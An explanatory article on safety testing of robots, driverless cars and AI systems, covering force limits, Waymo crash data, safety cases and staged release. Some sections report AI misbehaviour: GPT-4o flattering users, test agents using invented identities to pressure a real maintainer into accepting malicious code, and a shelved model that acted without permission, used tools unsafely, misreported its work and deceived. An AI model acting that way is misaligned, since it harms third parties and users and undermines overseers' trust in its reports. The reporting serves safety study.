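Engineers can test how hard a robot would hit or trap someone by using a measuring device in place of a person. They work out where the robot's arm could trap or hit someone, put the device there, run the robot into it and compare the highest force and pressure with the limits. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications — Test methods for measuring forces and pressures* (2023) describes the procedure. Clamping and impact have separate tests because a trapped hand can't move away from the robot, but a person's arm hit in open space can. In an impact test, the device can move when the robot hits it or stay fixed, in which case the engineers convert the reading.

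The robot must meet both a pressure limit and a force limit. DGUV (2019) combines them in a simple rule, where A is the contact area, p is the pressure limit and F is the force limit:

permitted force = pA for small areas, and F once pA reaches F

Behrens and colleagues propose that a robot clamping a person's palm should exert no more than 60 newtons per square centimetre and no more than 150 newtons in total. A part of the robot that touches one square centimetre may therefore press with up to 60 newtons. For contact areas of 2.5 square centimetres or more, the limit is 150 newtons.

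The method doesn't cover friction, shearing or hazards such as falls. A robot could pass the test at every place on the body and still knock an unsteady person over. The kitchen robot's makers would need a separate test for scalds, since even a gentle touch can tip a pot.

### Who was missing from the measurements

Behrens and colleagues accepted only people aged 16 to 67 and excluded anyone whose health might cause complications or distort the results. Their doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because an impact there might damage important nerves. The proposed neck limits are therefore the temple limits plus 20%. The researchers also did not test women's chest muscles. DGUV warns that its results can't readily be applied to people who are ill.

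These gaps matter less in a factory with healthy adult workers, the people the limits were meant for. The 2025 ISO standard excludes consumer products, healthcare and places open to the public, so it doesn't cover the kitchen robot. The robot's makers could use the factory limits, but they would have no measurements for a child whose head is level with the worktop or a grandparent with fragile skin.

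### Failures that nobody may stage

Even mild pain required precautions. Behrens and colleagues had ethics committee approval and insured every participant. They began with arms and legs, and moved on to more sensitive parts of the body only after confirming that pain began well below the force that causes injury. Nobody was injured. In the Mainz study, 12,047 measurements left 16 small bruises.

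Researchers can ethically stage only harmless failures with people, such as a missing coffee cup or a wrong drawer when no patient is waiting. They can't drop a pot of boiling water next to an unprotected person, so they have to study the worst cases with dummies, instruments or simulation.

The kitchen robot's makers can study the accident in two parts. They can watch where people stand while the robot carries a pot of cold water, then make the robot drop a pot of boiling water beside a dummy fitted with temperature sensors. They can combine the results to estimate how often a drop would scald someone. But the estimate assumes that people stand as close to boiling water as they do to cold, and that they don't try to catch the pot.

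## What happened after release

Once the kitchen robot is in people's homes, its makers can see whether users stand as close to boiling water as they did to cold water in the trials. Driverless cars already have a large public record of how they behave among people. They crash much less often than human drivers, but crash totals don't include some of their failures.

### Crashes per mile

Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. The study is peer-reviewed but comes from Waymo itself. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates than human drivers for all three outcomes measured: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or death. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats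 Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* puts the reduction in suspected serious injuries at 85%.

The researchers also sorted the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with an injury were 96% less frequent than among human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the 11 types was significantly more common.

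For the human benchmark, the researchers used police crash reports and mileage estimates from the areas where Waymo operates. They counted only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo's cars used, which excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. According to its safety data page, Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of human drivers' injury crashes that are never reported to police. It doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

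By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. The table compares their crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
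| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injury when vehicles collide at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. There were only three serious crashes, but allowing for chance alone, the true reduction in such crashes would still be between about 85% and 99%. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. This fits RAND's calculation that 275 million miles without a death would be needed.

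An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, supports the general result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* uses federal crash data from 2021 to 2024 and reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Because the estimate is based on only 64 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

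IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 35% in San Francisco, 71% in Los Angeles and 76% in Phoenix, but 4% higher in Austin. According to Collision Repair Mag, the Austin figure comes from only about 555,000 miles. At the average human rate in the study, human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one more or one fewer Waymo crash would have changed the Austin result by more than 40 percentage points.

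For San Francisco, Waymo's page shows 90% fewer injury crashes. IIHS found a 35% reduction there, but it covered different years and also counted crashes without injuries. Across all four cities, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The cars' advantage therefore seems to depend a good deal on how serious a crash has to be before it counts.

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end crashes, and usually the other driver hits the Waymo. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied federal reports on driverless cars from all companies. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit someone else about 12 times for every 100 times someone hit it. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Jang points out that abrupt braking could distort this ratio by making other drivers hit the cars more often. But *Rise of the machines*,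 the full IIHS study, found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, and that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did. Drivers behind Waymo's cars therefore seem able to cope with the way the cars brake.

### Objections to the crash figures

Waymo's cars often drive empty between trips, when they have no passengers to injure. Jang found no passenger in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the crashes that Jang compared with human ones, somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless cases and 66% of the human cases. The share was 44% when the driverless car had a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human cases. Waymo replies that crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. This is a good answer, since empty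 seats can't explain that drop.

Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* that the IIHS study's average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The comparison shows what happens when Waymo replaces ordinary driving, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Waymo's weighting by district may not fully account for such differences, and the company acknowledges that it can't adjust for the time of day.

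Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found that its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models. The better safety equipment in newer cars therefore explains little of the difference.

The companies' crash reports are another weak point. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint Real*, argues that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Companies must report even trivial contacts, so researchers have to work out which ones would have led to a police report, partly from the companies' own descriptions. Jang had a language model read these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model recognized this in only seven. In 46%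 of the crashes where the report named a police agency, the model judged the crash too minor for the police because the description didn't mention the police.

This problem affects Waymo's own comparison less, because the comparison takes injuries and airbag deployments mainly from fixed fields in the report. A company could still fill in those fields wrongly, but someone would be more likely to notice that than a detail missing from a description.

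Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for other companies, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS found enough mileage data only for Waymo. The rules also apply only to road vehicles, so the makers of a kitchen arm or a pavement delivery robot would have to publish both accidents and hours of use before anyone could make a similar comparison.

Finally, Waymo combines the miles from all versions of its software, so its long record is good evidence about its cars so far but weaker evidence about the next update. If a new version drove ten million miles without a serious injury, by the 3/n rule its true serious-injury rate could still be as high as 0.3 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.21.

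### Failures on the road

In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. Uber was still testing its system on public roads, and the employee behind the wheel, who was supposed to intervene, was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't predict her path.

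Uber suspended its road tests and later resumed them with two employees in each car. It had relied on a person to catch the system's mistakes, but people tend to stop watching a machine when they seldom have to intervene. A second employee makes it more likely that someone is watching, but the software also had to be changed to account for people crossing the road at any point.

In 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then tried to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, and California banned Cruise's driverless cars, as *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record* recounts. Cruise recalled the software so that its cars would stay stopped after such a crash.

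Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash, but it is dangerous when the car hasn't detected a person underneath it. Even if no car could have avoided the first impact, a test that ended there would not have revealed the failure to detect the person.

**Waymo and school buses, 2025–2026.** Waymo requires a safety case, a structured argument that the cars are safe enough, before it releases a new configuration. Its cars nevertheless drove past school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms extended, when drivers are required to stop. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one such bus. Federal regulators opened an investigation in October, and the school district in Austin documented 19 illegal passes, according to Michigan Public (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software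 recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) describes a fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on.

Waymo had trouble keeping its cars from passing stopped school buses. In a letter on 5 November, the company assured the district that software updates were in place, but School Bus Fleet reports that five of the 19 passes happened after the letter. Waymo updated the software again on 17 November and said its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. It refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. In December it announced a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

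The recall didn't end the problem. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car came upon a stopped school bus in Austin. NTSB investigators report that a remote agent in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt, and the car then resumed driving and passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including a passenger car behind the Waymo. The NTSB has since added a case from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370. Koopman says in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall failed to fully address the issue, and expects the final report to take one to two years.

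Waymo's chief safety officer said in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers were. The lack of collisions explains why the problem doesn't appear in the crash figures. To check the comparison with human drivers, an outsider would need to know how often each group meets a stopped school bus and how often each drives past. Nineteen passes in 200 encounters would be alarming, but 19 in 200,000 might well be better than the human record. In either case, it would be unacceptable to leave a known fault unrepaired.

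The number of buses its cars meet also determines how soon Waymo can show that a repair works. If the cars had been wrongly passing one bus in 100, Waymo would need about 300 correct stops in a row to show with 95% confidence that the new rate was lower. A few weeks without an error would be weak evidence unless the cars had met about that many buses.

### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's tests.

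Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts talk to the model, and checked for dangerous answers. It also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users' reactions. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions over the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

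A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because if people like flattery, adding users only makes the wrong result more certain. OpenAI had also trained the update using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and then used similar ratings to judge whether the training had worked. The test and the training therefore shared a weakness, as a robot's policy and safety monitor do when they rely on the same camera.

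OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the flattery in combination. This resembles the pot accident, in which the long reach and the forgotten water were each harmless alone. OpenAI also says that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was much less common a year earlier. Flattery can do much more damage to someone deciding whether to stop taking medicine than to someone asking about a poem.

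OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions and then restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for flattery, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good, and to try some updates first with volunteers, which would limit how many people encounter a new fault. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a bad update can affect many people even if it lasts only a few days.

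### A test that reached real people

Testing agents that can act on the internet can do harm before they are released. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, running it 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, which occurred in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The investigation found no evidence of harm outside the test, but AISI says that in several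 cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert.

Unlike the volunteers in the pain experiments, the maintainer had never agreed to take part. AISI had considered that the agents might use the internet to download tools, but hadn't expected them to use it against people. Mistaken instructions explain only part of this behavior. In some runs they led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but in other runs an agent behaved the same way with all the information it needed.

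Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The 21% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 takes such actions. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The tested versions also lacked the usual filters, and AISI can't yet tell how far the agents believed the situation was fictional. AISI declined Scientific American's interview requests but has said it intends to have the evaluation group METR review the incident.

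AISI is now adding tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and checks that each challenge has a permitted solution. The kitchen robot's makers would likewise build a barrier before letting a new policy move a full pot near anyone, even if they expected it to move the pot safely.

### Which failures a wider search could have found

These cases are useful for working out what the tests left out, but they can't show how often testing before release works. They became known because something went wrong, whereas faults that developers find in simulation rarely make the news. OpenAI and AISI also chose to publish detailed accounts of their mistakes, and other organisations may have had similar failures without publishing them.

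| Failure | What the tests needed | Could a wider search have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | People who cross a dark road anywhere | Yes, by varying where they cross |
| Cruise | A person under the car, and a run that continues after the crash | Only if testers thought to include what happens after a crash |
| School buses | A run that continues after the car stops, and a remote agent who can make mistakes | Yes for the first fault, and for the January case if the remote agent was part of the test |
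| GPT-4o | A measure of flattery, applied to the finished update | Yes, once somebody had chosen to measure it |
| UK test | Simulated outsiders whom an agent could try to deceive | Only if testers had thought of outsiders as possible targets |

The Uber crash is the clearest argument for testing a wider range of scenarios. People often cross roads away from crossings, and a program that varied where a simulated pedestrian crossed would soon have reached the dangerous situation. A stopped school bus is just as ordinary. In both cases, testers might have found the problem by running more scenarios of a kind they already knew about.

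The Cruise accident would have been much harder to find. Adaptive stress testing ends a run when it reaches a failure, so the run would have ended at the first impact, before the car pulled over. Testers would have had to treat the moments after a collision as a separate scenario. Rare sequences like this make up the heavy tail discussed earlier.

Testing GPT-4o on more scenarios would not have helped without a different way to judge its answers. A search through a million conversations that scored answers by whether users liked them could have ranked the most flattering ones highest. The UK test did not include people outside the task. Testers can now simulate a software maintainer and check whether an agent tries to deceive the maintainer, but AISI had not anticipated this situation before July.

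A broad test can expose a weak system quickly. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system showed only six of 14 required skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous situations. At the rate in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars would drive about 780,000 miles between crashes serious enough for a police report. As a system improves, its developers have to search longer for the next failure, and a member of the public is more likely to encounter it before they do.

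## Using test results to decide on release

No single test is enough for the kitchen robot's makers to decide whether to release it. They have load tests, simulations, a study in which people cooked with cold water, and perhaps some field records from an earlier model. A *safety case*, like the one Waymo requires before a release, links such evidence to a claim that the robot is safe enough for stated operating conditions.

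### A safety case for one pot

The makers start with a broad claim, for example that the robot is safe enough for a kitchen with one adult, and divide it into narrower claims they can test. One might be that the robot never drops a pot as a result of holding too much weight for how far its arm is extended.

The argument could be that the arm can hold 3 kg at one metre, that the robot weighs a pot before carrying it, and that a separate circuit blocks any movement in which weight multiplied by reach would exceed 80% of the arm's limit. The table gives invented evidence for the argument's four assumptions.

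| Assumption | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The arm can hold 3 kg at one metre | Twenty new arms each held the load for an hour | Motors may weaken after years of use |
| The robot weighs pots correctly | In 3,000 weighings, none was more than 5% off | By the 3/n rule, one weighing in 1,000 could still be worse, and the water in the test pots was still |
| The circuit blocks every overload | Engineers checked the design, and a search of 10,000 simulated meals found no overload | The simulator and the circuit may use the same wrong figure for the arm's limit |
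| The pot gets no heavier on the way | Thirty people cooked with the robot, and nobody added anything to a moving pot | If one user in 200 does this, a group of 30 has an 86% chance of not including one |

The last assumption, the only one about what users do, is the weakest. A pot that weighs 2 kg at a reach of one metre uses 67% of the arm's limit, so the circuit lets the robot lift it. If the user then pours in another 1.5 litres, the load rises to 3.5 kg and the arm drops the pot. The makers could have the circuit check the weight throughout the movement, but they would also need a safe way for the robot to put down a pot that has become too heavy. Even a perfect argument about overloads would not cover pots that slip from the gripper, which need a separate claim.

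### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products. The standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published it in 2020, and Koopman, who devised the two imaginary roads, led the original proposal. Developers who follow the standard write a safety case for the whole product. They have to cover a long list of topics, including sensors, machine learning, maintenance and interactions with people, and give reasons for leaving out any that don't apply.

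The standard also requires an independent assessment and *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the assumptions in the case still hold after release. One indicator might be how often the pot's weight changes while the robot is carrying it.

UL 4600 requires developers to justify their own definition of acceptable risk. It doesn't set a pass mark or a required number of test miles, so conforming to the standard doesn't mean a product's failure rate is below any particular figure.

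### How Waymo decides

Waymo tests its cars in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). On a closed course, testers can stage dangerous situations that a car would rarely meet on the road. On public roads, a trained operator may take over before a collision, so Waymo simulates what would have happened without the intervention. In more than six million miles of driving around Phoenix, its cars had 18 real collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations added another 29, more than half of the total. The simulated outcomes depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

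*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) gives the company's standard for approving a release as the "absence of unreasonable risk" for the particular vehicle, place and kind of service. Waymo's engineers and safety specialists weigh all the results together rather than relying on any single measurement.

This makes sense, since a good average over millions of miles shouldn't cancel out a car's failure to stop for a child on a closed course. But an outsider can't repeat the judgement as they could a calculation, and the company that wants to release the car also approves it. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that cars can pass such a review and still fail in an ordinary situation.

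### The risk of arguing for the answer one wants

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't.

In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the case was full of errors. It also found that work on it had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, after 30 years of successful flying.

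Defenders of safety cases reply that an independent assessor can challenge the developers' reasoning. This helps most if the assessor can run new tests. An assessor who reads only the documents the developers supply may never learn about hazards they omit, such as a user pouring water into a moving pot. An assessor who depends on the developers for future work also has a reason not to challenge them too strongly.

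Developers can also search for *defeaters*, the term safety engineers use for reasons to doubt part of the argument. The kitchen robot's makers could give a separate team a month to make the arm drop a pot in any way a user plausibly might, and record every attempt in the safety case, including those that failed. The quality diversity searches described earlier do much the same in simulation. This largely meets Leveson's objection, since she also wants analysts to look for ways the system could be unsafe. But it works only if the team is free to challenge the argument's assumptions. A search that keeps the pot's weight fixed during each run will miss any failure caused by adding water.

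### Releasing in stages

Suppose the makers first put the robot in 50 homes, and in each home it does 20 tasks a day for 60 days without dropping anything. That makes 60,000 tasks, so they can be 95% confident that it drops something in fewer than about one task in 20,000. If they then sell it to 5,000 homes, it will do 100,000 tasks a day, and a rate of one in 20,000 would mean five drops a day.

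An intermediate stage lets the makers learn faster while limiting the damage. The table assumes a true rate of exactly one drop in 20,000 tasks.

| Homes | Days needed for 60,000 tasks | Average number of drops |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | One every 20 days |
| 500 | 6 | One every 2 days |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | Five a day |

Robots in 500 homes do as many tasks in six days as in the whole first stage. If the makers need two days to notice a drop and stop all the robots, they can expect about one more drop in that time, compared with ten if they had gone straight to 5,000 homes. They should decide beforehand what will make them stop, because after months of preparation they may be tempted to dismiss the first drop as a fluke.

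Supporting a claim of less than one drop a month across 5,000 homes would take about nine million tasks without a drop. That many tasks would take almost 25 years in 50 homes, or three months in 5,000. The makers would then have to either expose customers to the risk while gathering the evidence or rely on something other than counting drops, such as the overload circuit.

The makers also learn little about unusual kitchens from the first 50 homes, since nearly 300 of the 5,000 could still have a layout in which the robot regularly drops pots. They can reduce this problem by choosing varied homes for the first stage instead of taking the first 50 volunteers.

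### Monitoring and limits on use

A monitor that watches the robot during use can stop some failures before they do harm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents one that doesn't need to be trained on examples of failures. Its first part compares the robot's successive plans. Many learned policies plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts differ greatly, the robot is probably behaving erratically. The second part uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing, because a robot can be stuck without being erratic.

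Neither check would necessarily prevent the pot accident. A policy with no information about the water may plan the same smooth movement every time, and the task appears to be going well until the arm reaches its limit. A weight sensor would be more useful.

False alarms matter too. Suppose a monitor prevents nine drops out of ten but also stops the robot needlessly in 1% of tasks. If 5,000 homes would otherwise have a total of five drops a day, the monitor would prevent four or five and cause about 1,000 needless stops. Users who see more than 200 false alarms for every real one may start to override the monitor.

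Makers can also restrict the operating conditions. If they sell the robot only for kitchens where the stove is within 60 cm of the arm, they no longer have to show that it can carry a full pot at one metre. However, someone may move the robot or remodel the kitchen, so a limit the robot checks itself is safer than one in the manual. A limit on where the robot works is also easier to enforce than a limit on who stands next to it.

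### When an update needs new tests

Under its 2020 method, Waymo makes a new readiness decision before it uses new software, changes important hardware, removes the human operator or significantly extends the operating conditions. The amount of new testing can depend on the change.

A safety case records which evidence supports which assumption, which helps developers decide what to retest after a change. If the kitchen robot's makers fit a stronger motor, they have to repeat the load tests, but not the weighing tests if the scale is unchanged. If they retrain the policy, the evidence about the separate circuit may still be valid, but they have to repeat the simulated searches and the trials with people because those tested the old policy. Even a change in how the robot behaves around people can matter. If the new version pauses beside the user for longer, more people may use the pause to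 add water.

### The rules in late 2026

Road vehicles now have the most detailed international rules. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that their system drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also run an audited safety management system, record safety data and monitor their vehicles after release.

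The forum adopted the requirements under two international agreements. One version is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives those countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The other version is a global technical regulation, which each country decides how to put into national law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reproduces UN session reports, lists the United States and China among those that voted for it. But the law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), says the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text into its own rules.

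The safety case is central to both versions. Sidley notes that the draft contained general requirements, such as not causing collisions, but no numerical thresholds. Regulators can ask for further tests, and a late amendment requires manufacturers to document the limitations of each simulation system they use. Manufacturers also have to describe the other road users that the vehicle will meet, and an annex lists pedestrian and cyclist behaviours. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, adds that the draft covers safe interaction between the system and its user.

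The comparison with a human driver is open to interpretation. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* refers to a "competent and careful" driver and lets manufacturers explain how they apply the idea, without recommending any one approach. Waymo's crash figures would not be enough on their own to show that its cars meet this standard, because they compare the cars with average drivers.

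These vehicle rules do not cover pavement delivery robots or kitchen arms. The table lists four other sets of rules relevant to robots or AI systems.

| Rules | Position in October 2026 | Testing | Human behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | A risk assessment and the tests needed to show that the machine is safe; an outside body must assess some machine-learning safety functions | Foreseeable misuse, and contact and stress when people share a space with the machine |
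| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules | Tests before release against measures and thresholds set in advance | Foreseeable misuse, and people's tendency to trust the system too much |
| ISO 13482, for personal care robots | Voluntary standard, first published in 2014; its revision extends it to service robots | Inspection, measurement and practical tests of the safety measures | Foreseeable misuse, as part of the risk assessment |
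| ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance | In preparation | Not final | Not final |

Balancing robots need their own standard because the usual emergency response, cutting the power, doesn't suit them. Cutting the power stops an arm bolted to a bench, but it may make a two-legged robot fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect.

None of these rules sets a minimum number of people who must try a robot before its release. The kitchen robot's makers would have to consider that a user might forget the water, since that mistake is foreseeable. They could do so with a paragraph in the risk assessment or with a trial of 600 people, depending largely on how demanding their assessor was.

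### A release that tests stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because of its internal test results. The model was supposed to carry out complex tasks in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex with little human help. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misinformed users about what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

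Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less prone to "model laziness", which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* describes as giving up when a task becomes hard. Jain presented the decision as a trade-off. An agent that never gives up may look for a way around a restriction, while one that asks permission at every step is of little use. Developers therefore have to test for both faults after they try to correct either one.

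OpenAI used its own tests. A company has strong reasons to release a finished model, so its decision to hold one back is more convincing than a pass on the same tests would have been. But the press accounts don't include failure rates or the result required for release, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether earlier models would have passed.

Outside tests give some reason for concern about the earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. Mint reports that AISI found it more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulation. If OpenAI published its tests and thresholds, outside evaluators could run the tests on both versions, and on the next one, to see whether the model had improved or the company had lowered its standard.
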